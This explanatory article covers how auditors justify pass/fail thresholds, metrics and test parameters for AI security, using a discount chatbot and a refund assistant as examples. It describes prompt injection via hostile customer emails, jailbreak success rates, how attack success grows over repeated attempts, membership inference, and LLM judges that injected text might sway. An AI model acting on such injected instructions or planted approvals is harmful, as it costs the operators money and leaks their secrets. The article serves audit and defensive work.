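# Justifying pass/fail thresholds, metrics and test parameters in AI security audits

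## What an AI security audit decides and why its numbers need reasons

An AI security audit is an independent assessment of whether an AI system resists attack well enough for a stated purpose. Such systems face ordinary computer intrusions as well as attacks that work only against AI. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from a workshop that Germany's federal cybersecurity office co-organised, lists three kinds of AI-specific attack: adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave), poisoning (tampering with the data it learns from) and privacy attacks (extracting confidential information from it).

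An AI security audit usually ends in a pass or a fail, and people who took no part in it, such as a regulator or a company buying the system, then rely on that verdict. The verdict depends on choices about how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be, and what share of attacks can succeed before the system fails. Without reasons for those choices, nobody can justify the verdict.

### A test and an audit

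A tester can attack a system and report that four attacks in a hundred succeeded, but more testing of the same kind won't show whether that rate is acceptable. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) write that tests produce observations about behaviour under particular conditions, while an audit must judge whether the evidence is adequate for a stated objective. Brown (2026) makes the same distinction in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, written for the audit firm BABL AI. Testing supplies evidence, and in a layer above it an independent practitioner weighs that evidence and issues an opinion that others can reasonably rely on.

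Accountants have long used this distinction. Their main text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on anything other than historical accounts. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence of good enough quality to conclude how well something meets criteria. The IAASB distinguishes this from an agreed-upon procedures engagement, where the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks and the practitioner reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. A red-team exercise, in which hired attackers report what they managed to break, looks much more like a list of findings than an audit.

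ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive opinion. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is wrong. Even reasonable assurance is less than absolute, because practitioners test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Tests of AI are extremely selective because, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, the range of possible inputs is too large for anyone to test them all. An auditor therefore always has to draw conclusions about untried attacks from the ones that were tried.

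A limited assurance audit is cheaper than a reasonable assurance audit and may examine fewer attacks, but it can't measure them against a less rigorous threshold. The IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

Other audits assess a company's management system. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is evidence that the company has policies, risk processes and documentation. As Brown notes, it is not evidence of how a particular AI system behaves. A certified company could still run a chatbot that reveals confidential information when a user repeats a request.

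### The parts of a criterion

Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor measures against. "The chatbot is secure" is a useless benchmark because two honest auditors could interpret it in opposite ways. Brown makes the same complaint about "the system is fair", which nobody can audit until someone specifies a measure, a tolerance and a source for both. A usable security criterion has seven parts, and a small invented example shows what each one does.

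Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot's instructions contain a staff discount code that the public must not learn.

- The *security claim* is a statement that a named system resists a named kind of attack to a stated degree under stated conditions. The retailer claims that visitors can only rarely get the chatbot to print the code.
- The *threat model* is the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. This attacker wants the discount, can only type messages, and has never seen the chatbot's instructions.
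- The *metric* is the quantity the test measures: the share of messages that make the chatbot print the code.
- *Test parameters* are settings of the test that can change its result. Twenty testers send five messages each. The sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the chatbot's choice of words, stands at zero.
- The *test data* are the hundred messages, all in English.
- The *threshold*, the value that separates a pass from a fail, is 5%.
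- The *decision rule* takes the auditor from result to verdict: pass if the observed share is no higher than the threshold.

Four testers each get the chatbot to reveal the code with one message. That is a rate of 4%, so the chatbot passes. We can change one part at a time and keep the other six fixed.

| Part changed | New setting | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security claim | Printing any part of the code counts as a leak | 9 of 100 messages | Fail |
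| Threat model | The testers have read the chatbot's instructions | 12 of 100 messages | Fail |
| Metric | Share of testers who get the code at least once | 4 of 20 testers, or 20% | Fail |
| Test parameter | Temperature matches the live website | 7 of 100 messages | Fail |
| Test data | Half the messages are in customers' other languages | 8 of 100 messages | Fail |
| Threshold | 2% | 4 of 100 messages | Fail |
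| Decision rule | Pass only if the 95% upper confidence bound is no higher than 5% | 4 of 100 messages, bound about 8.9% | Fail |

The confidence bound in the last row is the highest true leak rate still compatible with the results at the stated confidence. If the messages are independent, four leaks in a hundred are compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The verdict in that row flips even though the threshold is still 5%, so it helps to write down the decision rule separately from the threshold.

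Every row describes the same chatbot. In the rows that change the claim, the metric, the threshold or the decision rule, the auditor has only reread or recounted the original hundred messages. An auditor who chooses those four parts after seeing the results, perhaps with a client's launch date in mind, can therefore choose the verdict. Changing the threat model, the temperature or the languages requires a new test and reveals a different weakness. The original 4% was accurate for English messages at temperature zero from people who knew nothing about the chatbot, but few visitors to a live website are like that.

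None of the new settings is automatically right. A 2% threshold is stricter than a 5% one, but the audit still needs a reason for choosing it. If the code only takes a little off the price of socks, even 5% may be stricter than the retailer needs. If one leak is enough for someone to post the code online, counting messages was probably the wrong way to measure the risk from the start.

### What makes criteria suitable

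IAASB requires the practitioner to establish that the criteria are suitable before accepting the job, and again when planning the work. It lists five characteristics of suitable criteria.

*Relevant* criteria produce information that helps the intended users make a decision. The retailer has to decide whether the code can stay in the chatbot's instructions, and a score for how politely the chatbot refuses doesn't help with that. *Complete* criteria omit no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect the decision, so testing only in English is incomplete for a shop whose customers write in several languages. *Reliable* criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent measurements in similar circumstances, so someone has to decide in advance whether revealing half the code counts as a leak.

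*Neutral* criteria are free from bias. The criteria would be biased if the chatbot's developer supplied the hundred messages after training the chatbot to refuse exactly those. *Understandable* criteria give results that the intended users can follow. "Attack success rate: 4%" is not understandable if readers take it for the share of attackers who succeed, which in this case was 20%.

The users must also be able to see the criteria, since a pass against a secret threshold means little to them. An auditor who discovers partway through that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. If the auditor continues, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

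The five marks can conflict, particularly when auditors tailor their criteria, and IAASB leaves their relative weight to professional judgement. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a KPMG article in Compact, advises auditors to fit their criteria to the particular AI system and the people who depend on it. This should make the criteria more relevant, but it also makes audits harder to compare. The article acknowledges this risk and proposes limiting it through recognised frameworks and openness about how the auditor chose the criteria.

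A bigger limit is that quite different criteria can all be suitable for the same subject. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another counts repeat purchases within three months, and they get different answers. In the chatbot case, thresholds of 2% and 5% are equally neutral and easy to understand, so although the five marks rule out bad criteria, they don't determine which threshold to use.

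### Established criteria and criteria made for one engagement

Established criteria are those that a law or regulation sets, or that a recognised body of experts issues after a transparent process. IAASB lets the auditor presume that they are suitable if they are relevant to what the users need to know, unless something suggests otherwise. The auditor cannot presume that criteria designed for a single engagement are suitable, and has to assess them. Such criteria are unsuitable if they would lead to a misleading report. Ideally, the intended users or the client also acknowledge that these criteria serve the users' purposes, but this is not required.

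ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, tells its members that ISO/IEC 27001 is not a suitable criterion on its own. Although it is a widely recognised standard for managing information security, someone must first turn it into control objectives specific to the organisation. For laws, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to serve as a criterion by itself. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which leaves plenty of room for two such accounts.

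Brown's assessment is that most technical criteria for AI are made for one engagement. The best support for this comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission benchmarked its audit method to ISAE 3000. By Brown's account, the auditors coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk process and followed its own policies. But criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely absent, and firms had to build them from the text of the law and internal rules about what would suffice. BABL AI lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 in those audits, so Brown is hardly neutral about how well the framework held up. Admitting that the technical criteria were missing goes against that interest, which makes the admission more credible.

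The AI standards that auditors might use to fill this gap mostly concern organisations. Compact notes that ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditing ISO/IEC 42001 management systems, does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. Accountants are not about to fill the gap either. The March update of IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no standard for AI assurance. The closest item is information gathering on other specialised engagements, with digital tagging of company reports as its example.

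Technical knowledge of how to audit AI security has also been thin. In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues placed security among the aspects of AI where most of the work on auditability remained to be done, although their scores were rough estimates from experience and intuition. The problem is worse for systems whose output varies from run to run. Brown concedes that auditors have not settled how many outputs are enough for a sample.

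Better standards would help with a lot of this, but they can't set the right threshold for every deployment, because it depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The same chatbot could guard a discount code in a shop or medical records in a clinic, and a committee writing a general standard can't know which.

### Three kinds of reason

An auditor can defend a setting by citing a standard, expert judgement, or evidence that the setting fits the system and its threats.

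Citing a standard shows that the auditor didn't invent the number to suit the client, and it makes results easier to compare across audits. But it can't show that the number fits the system being audited. If the standard contains no number, the citation supports the auditor's procedure but not the threshold.

Experts can supply knowledge that a general text can't. A fraud manager knows what losses the shop can absorb, and a security researcher knows what attackers are trying this month. But neither can establish by opinion how often the chatbot leaks. Under IAASB's rules, a practitioner who uses an expert must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

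The auditor can answer questions of fact by measurement, such as how often the code leaks at the live website's temperature, or whether testing with English messages understates the problem. But someone with the authority to accept the loss has to decide how many leaks are acceptable, because measurement can't settle that. So a threshold will usually need at least two kinds of support, while a setting like the temperature may need only a look at how the live system runs.

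### The refund assistant

The discount chatbot can only talk. An assistant that can also act is a harder case, and more typical of current systems. For example, an online shop has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds through the shop's payment system. The owner wants to know whether it is safe to let the assistant issue refunds without an employee approving each one.

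The assistant's language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email together as text, and it may not distinguish between them. An outsider can exploit this by writing an email with sentences that look like instructions, such as a note that a manager has already approved the refund. Hiding commands in material a model reads is called prompt injection. If the model acts on the note, the shop loses money.

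The security claim is that *an outsider's email cannot trigger an unauthorised refund*. Most of its words need clarifying. "Outsider" could mean anyone able to send an email, including real customers with real orders. "Unauthorised" has to distinguish a refund that breaks the shop's rules from one that the rules allow but that a customer got by lying about a broken kettle, a lie that would also have fooled a human clerk. The meaning of "trigger" depends on whether the auditor is examining the model or the whole system. If the model asks for a refund and the payment system blocks it, the model has failed but the shop has lost nothing. "Cannot" is absolute, but the auditor will only see a finite number of emails.

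## Choosing a metric that measures the security claim

An auditor can test the refund claim by sending the assistant hostile emails and counting the refunds that follow. To turn the claim into a metric, the auditor has to decide which event counts as a successful attack and what to divide the count by.

### Matching the event to the claim

Suppose the auditor searches the assistant's replies for sentences like "I have issued your refund" and counts each one as a successful attack. The assistant might write that sentence when the payment system has blocked the refund, so the count would include cases where the shop lost nothing. The assistant might also issue a refund without mentioning it, and the auditor would miss a real loss. Counting the refunds in the payment system's records avoids both errors.

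If a proposed event could happen while the claim is true, or the claim could be false without the event happening, the metric measures something other than the claim.

Published research sometimes fails this check. Chu and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. They reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls that conclusion misleading because jailbreak studies count some harmless prompts as harmful. For example, a model's answer to a harmless question about an election isn't a security breach.

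The event can also happen without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore pairs each attack success rate with a baseline, the share of unmodified prompts that get an unsafe response. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly pays out on 3% of hostile emails, and on 2% of the same emails with the hidden instructions removed. Most of the wrong payouts are then due to bad refund decisions, and a better defence against prompt injection would prevent only a third of them.

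### Attempts and attackers

The most common security metric for language models is the attack success rate, and it comes in two forms:

attack success rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

attack success rate per attacker = attackers who succeed at least once ÷ all attackers

In the discount chatbot test, 4% of messages succeeded (the per-attempt rate), and 20% of testers succeeded at least once (the per-attacker rate). The per-attempt rate suits a claim about volume, such as how many of next year's hostile emails will cost the shop money. The per-attacker rate suits a secret like the discount code, because an attacker has no reason to continue after one success. A per-attacker rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor also states how many attempts each attacker had. Automated tests often have no separate attackers, so the people running them report the share of scenarios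 in which at least one attempt succeeded.

A low rate per attempt can turn into a high rate per attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for better than even odds. Sending 69 emails costs almost nothing, so a shop told that "99% of attacks fail" could badly misjudge its risk.

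### When attempts are not independent

Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the probability that the next succeeds. Attacks on AI systems often violate this assumption, which can make estimates that rely on it too high or too low.

If one scenario in a hundred always breaks and the other ninety-nine never do, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is also 1%. More generally, if scenarios can differ in difficulty and attempts within each are independent, an average of 1% per attempt is compatible with a success rate of anywhere from 1% to 63% over a hundred attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed 63%, because the later attempts are stronger than the first. Sending the same email a hundred times to a system at temperature zero is close to a single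 attempt, since the system will usually respond in the same way.

The same thing happens outside security. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested language models on elementary questions, each in four slightly different versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when a question counted only if they answered all four versions correctly four times each. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time, so the mistakes must have clustered in particular questions.

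It is safer to measure repeated attempts directly than to extrapolate from the average. If testers have made n attempts at a scenario and c of them succeeded, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from that record include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Kelly and colleagues use this formula for correct answers, and it works equally well for attacks. With two successes in 200 attempts, ten attempts have a 9.8% chance of including one. The auditor calculates this for each scenario and then averages the results, which preserves the differences between scenarios. But the formula ignores the order of the attempts, so it doesn't suit an attacker who improves along the way.

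### Published rates for one attempt and for many

Some developers now report how the success rate of prompt injection grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic does so in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests it ran on the model. The figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public hacking contests. In each scenario, hidden instructions are meant to make the model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

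The last column below applies the independence formula to each model's one-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Fable 5.1's prediction uses the unrounded rate of 0.07%, from five successes in 7,124 runs. Five successes are too few to reveal much clustering. Opus 5 and Fable 5 are both below the prediction, as we'd expect if some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

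Clustering is much clearer in Anthropic's own test of models that use a web browser. The test has ten attempts in each of 110 environments. With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 successes were in ten environments, where the success rate was 29%. If successes had been independent, they would have spread over about 26 environments. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attempts succeeded.

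### What an average can hide

An overall rate combines different kinds of task, and the buyer's system may resemble only one of them. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% in fifteen attempts combines 0.0% in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in tasks where the model operates a computer by clicking on its screen. The 4.1% is the relevant figure for a company that wants the model to click through its accounting software. The gap was far wider in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Citing that model's system card, VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks in a coding environment all failed, while attacks on a screen-based system without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

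An average can also mix results from different models. Anthropic's safety filters redirect some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 scenarios. But Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% is therefore a reasonable figure for the combined system in that test, but very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 alone. The 369 requests don't establish how secure Fable 5.1 is either, because the filters determined which requests reached it.

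Results for the same model and metric can differ between reports. Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 5 gave a rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while the Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, Gray Swan expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and added hundreds of attacks, and Anthropic switched on the filters that redirect requests. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who compared the old rate for one model with the new rate for another would be comparing results from two different tests.

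The remedy is to report a rate for each group of cases that matters to the claim, and to decide before testing whether the threshold applies to the overall rate or to each group. Group rates matter because if one kind of hostile email always works, attackers will soon send only that kind.

### Accuracy under attack

Some AI systems sort things instead of writing or acting, and for these, testers often report accuracy under attack:

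accuracy under attack = inputs classified correctly after the attack ÷ all inputs tested

A robustness figure needs a description of the attack next to it. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence of robustness to one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to another. An image classifier that copes with random noise may still fail in fog, or when someone alters the image on purpose.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Suppose a shop's filter classifies 980 of 1,000 emails correctly, including 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones. The fraudsters then reword their emails, and the filter misses all 50. Its accuracy falls only from 98% to 94%, because it still handles honest emails as well as before. The auditor should calculate accuracy only on the emails that an attacker would alter, where it falls from 80% to zero.

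### Attacks that reveal training data

Averages are especially misleading as measures of privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has someone's record tries to determine whether a model was trained on it. If a clinic trained the model on its patients' files, confirming that the record was used reveals that the person was a patient there.

The attack gives each record a score, and the attacker names as members all those above some cutoff. Two rates describe the result:

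true-positive rate = members the attack names ÷ all members

false-positive rate = non-members the attack names ÷ all non-members

Lowering the cutoff raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, so the auditor sets a small limit on the false-positive rate and reports the highest true-positive rate the attack can reach within that limit. Testers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, also report one error rate at a fixed level of the other.

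A test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members shows why this is better than accuracy. Suppose one attack identifies ten members with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else. On average it is right about 1,005 of the 2,000 records, an accuracy of 50.25%, which looks like guessing. But if the attacker names only the ten certain cases, the true-positive rate is 1% with no false positives, and ten people have been revealed as patients. A second attack might be right 60% of the time without being sure about anyone. It is more dangerous as measured by accuracy, but its user can't say with confidence that any particular person was a patient.

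The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many people the attacker searches through. An attacker looking for 1,000 patients among 100,000 residents would wrongly name 990 people at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if the attack found every patient, almost half the people it named would not be patients. At 0.01%, the attacker would wrongly name about ten people. An auditor can record this calculation in the audit file to justify the chosen rate.

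### How the scorer changes the result

All these metrics depend on a judgment of whether each attack succeeded. When success depends on the wording of a reply, testers often use a second language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successes, and its *specificity* is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures.

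*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the rate the judge reports and the true one:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Rearranging the equation gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

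true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the auditor runs it on cases that people have already labelled, called a calibration set. The same formula can correct for human judges' mistakes if the auditor has a more reliable record to check their labels against.

For realistic error rates we can borrow a judge from another field. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, GPT-5.4 had to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. Suppose an equally accurate judge reads the results of 1,000 hostile emails and marks 50 attacks as successful. The measured rate is 5%, and the corrected rate is

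(0.050 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) ≈ 2.2%

About 31 of the 50 successes the judge recorded were probably false alarms. At a 3% threshold, the system fails on the measured rate but passes on the corrected one.

Passing the system on that basis would be rash, though, because the specificity estimate rests on three mistakes in 94 cases. With two mistakes, the corrected rate would be 3.4% and the system would fail; with four, it would be 0.9%. If the judge had marked 30 attacks as successful instead of 50, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. This judge produces false alarms on about 3% of failed attacks, so it is poorly suited to measuring attacks that succeed 1% of the time. When successes are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, and the auditor needs many failed attacks in the calibration set to estimate it well.

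The correction also requires a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the judge is only slightly better, the denominator is close to zero and the result becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the calibration set. That may not hold if the calibration set contains polite emails and the test contains hostile ones, particularly since the judge is a language model and the hidden instructions might work on it too. If the judge makes more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's, it can even reverse a comparison between the two systems.

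It is often better not to use a judge. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside each environment checks whether the injected instruction took effect. An auditor can do the same wherever a successful attack leaves a trace in a database or a payment log.

### The metric for the refund assistant

The refund assistant leaves such a trace. Its metric is the share of hostile emails that trigger an unauthorised refund:

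hostile emails that trigger an unauthorised refund ÷ all hostile emails sent

The event is a payment in the shop's records, because the claim is about refunds, not what the assistant writes. The auditor should also log any refund request that the payment system blocks, since a blocked request shows that only one control kept the attacker from getting the money.

The auditor can avoid needing a judge by attaching most of the test emails to orders that don't qualify for a refund under the shop's rules. Any payment on those orders is then unauthorised. Some fraudsters will have a genuine claim and try to inflate it, so other test emails should come from customers who are owed a small refund. For these emails, the auditor compares the amount paid with the amount the rules allow.

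The denominator includes emails that the shop's spam filter stops, because the claim covers the whole system and a filtered email can't harm the shop. However, a client could easily lower the rate by adding a thousand weak emails to the test, so the metric is meaningful only if the choice of attacks is defensible.

Counting by email makes sense because the shop's losses grow with the number of hostile emails that succeed, and the shop can later check the rate against its own inbox. But a fraudster who fails can write again, so the auditor should also report the share of testers who get at least one unauthorised refund within a fixed number of emails. The report should also include the rate for the same emails without their hidden instructions. All these figures count an unauthorised refund for a television the same as one for a pair of socks, so the auditor needs to record the amounts as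 well.

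## Citing laws and standards, with and without numbers

The refund assistant now has a metric, the share of hostile emails that trigger an unauthorised refund, but no threshold. The EU AI Act does not set one for refunds or for any other attack. If the auditor writes in the file that the share may be no higher than 1%, "as the EU AI Act requires", the 1% is still the auditor's own number, and the citation does not justify it.

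A citation can justify only what the source specifies. Some sources specify a number. For example, US guidelines on logging in with a face or a fingerprint set a maximum rate at which the system may accept the wrong person. Other sources specify a test method, such as how to count successful spoofs, but no pass mark. Many laws impose only a duty to choose a number and defend it. All of these are worth citing, but it is a mistake to cite a duty or a method as if it were a number.

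### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who can get a loan. A shop's refund assistant isn't among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, so these duties probably don't apply to it. They would apply if the shop also used the assistant to judge customers' creditworthiness, for example to decide who may pay in instalments. The provisions are still relevant here because they show what a law on thresholds looks like.

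Under Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout its life. Article 15(5) requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses, with defences "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". It lists the attacks that defences should address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It gives no success rate, number of attempts or level of attacker skill.

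Official benchmarks may not fill the gap for security. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it names only accuracy and robustness, so cybersecurity would have to fall under "any other relevant performance metrics".

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) tested the system. Buyers will therefore at least see that level, although the provider chooses it.

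Article 9(8) is closer to what an auditor needs. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on a rate or probability, such as "at most 1% of hostile emails". The words "prior defined" rule out choosing the threshold after seeing the results. An auditor can therefore cite Article 9(8) as a reason to have a threshold, fix it before testing and fit it to the system's purpose, but not as a reason to prefer 1% to 2%.

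Annex IV lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. For a security test, these are the relevant entries:

- the testing procedures, the test data and their main characteristics, the metrics, and the logs and reports, which the responsible people must date and sign (point 2(g));
- the cybersecurity measures (point 2(h));
- why the performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system (point 4);
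- the risk management system under Article 9 (point 5);
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if there were none, a detailed description of how the provider met the requirements instead (point 7).

Point 4 of Annex IV requires providers to justify their metrics, but no point explicitly requires them to justify their thresholds. That justification has to come under point 5, which refers to Article 9, where thresholds are covered. A provider could fill in every heading of the annex without explaining why the limit is 1%.

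For most Annex III uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. No outside body has to approve the threshold before the system goes on sale, although a national authority can ask for the file later. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automating compliance checks, accepts that the Act supplies no number and has the provider declare and justify one.

### When these duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and changed the dates on which the high-risk duties begin. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Many guides still give the old date, 2 August 2026.

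The new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets them out, are:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as those for recruitment, education or access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, for which the National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples.

Most systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So an auditor working in December 2026 can cite Article 15 as existing law that will apply later, but can't write that a CV-sorting tool breaches it.

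### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 is deliberately vague. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests these standards from European standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, which work through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once a standard is finished, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

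After that publication, the authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards remain voluntary, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness assessment under the Act, points out. A provider can meet the requirements another way, but must then explain how under point 7 of Annex IV.

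An auditor can use the presumption to decide whether the provider has complied with the law, but not to estimate how often attacks succeed. If a standard tolerates a weak defence, a system with that defence can conform. The Act allows for this in Article 82, which lets an authority act against a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk.

The presumption also applies only once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal. The Commission said so in its February reply, and added that it had not yet published a reference to any standard for the AI Act. Without that reference, a finished standard from a respected body can be useful evidence of good practice, but it gives a provider no legal protection.

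Being an international standard isn't enough either. The Commission concluded that the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for covering the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards define risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A leak that exposes customers at no cost to the company could therefore be a small risk under ISO's definition and a large one under the Act's.

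No single standard will cover a whole security threshold either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) matches the draft European standards (marked "prEN") to the Act's articles: prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), it deals with how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. The same paper notes that scientists don't generally agree on acceptable thresholds or error rates across fields, which would make standardising them extremely complex.

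### The draft standard for AI cybersecurity

The draft most relevant to security audits is CEN's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), which supports Article 15(5). According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. If those criteria included numbers, they would solve much of the auditor's problem.

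Under the draft, the provider describes the circumstances in which the system operates (clause 6), identifies its vulnerabilities (clause 7) and the threats to it (clause 8), determines which risks are relevant (clause 9), selects defences (clause 10), tests them (clause 11) and documents all of this work (clause 12). For each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15(5), clause 10 includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Clause 10.6 separately covers threats to generative AI.

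Much of this suits the refund assistant. The draft covers attacks like the fraudster's email, which it calls "indirect prompt injection". It is meant for high-risk systems but can also apply to others, so the shop could adopt it voluntarily. Clause 11 has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. These headings correspond to test parameters and parts of the threat model that an auditor has to justify anyway.

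The introduction, scope and definitions of prEN 18282, which CEN's members publish as a free sample, contain no numerical threshold. If the draft sets one, it is most likely in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". The table of contents lists that clause on page 39 with four other headings, so it is probably only a paragraph or two long and unlikely to include a table of limits for each kind of attack. Clause 2 states that the draft has no normative references, so it can't bring in a number by making another standard compulsory. An auditor who wants to cite prEN 18282 for a number should first check that clause 11.9 contains it.

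An objective criterion doesn't need to be numerical. "The provider has tested every attack identified under clause 8 and kept the logs" is objective because two auditors with the same file would agree on whether it is true. But a system could meet that criterion even if a third of the attacks succeeded. The draft's introduction suggests that the committee intended something closer to this kind of criterion than to a pass mark. The aim is an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, the Act's own phrase, and the draft offers no guarantee against all attacks. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

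The draft also covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. In the refund example, the most effective control may be a conventional one, such as a rule in the payment system that blocks any refund above the order's value. An auditor who cited only prEN 18282 would have given no basis for testing that rule, even though it could determine whether the shop loses money.

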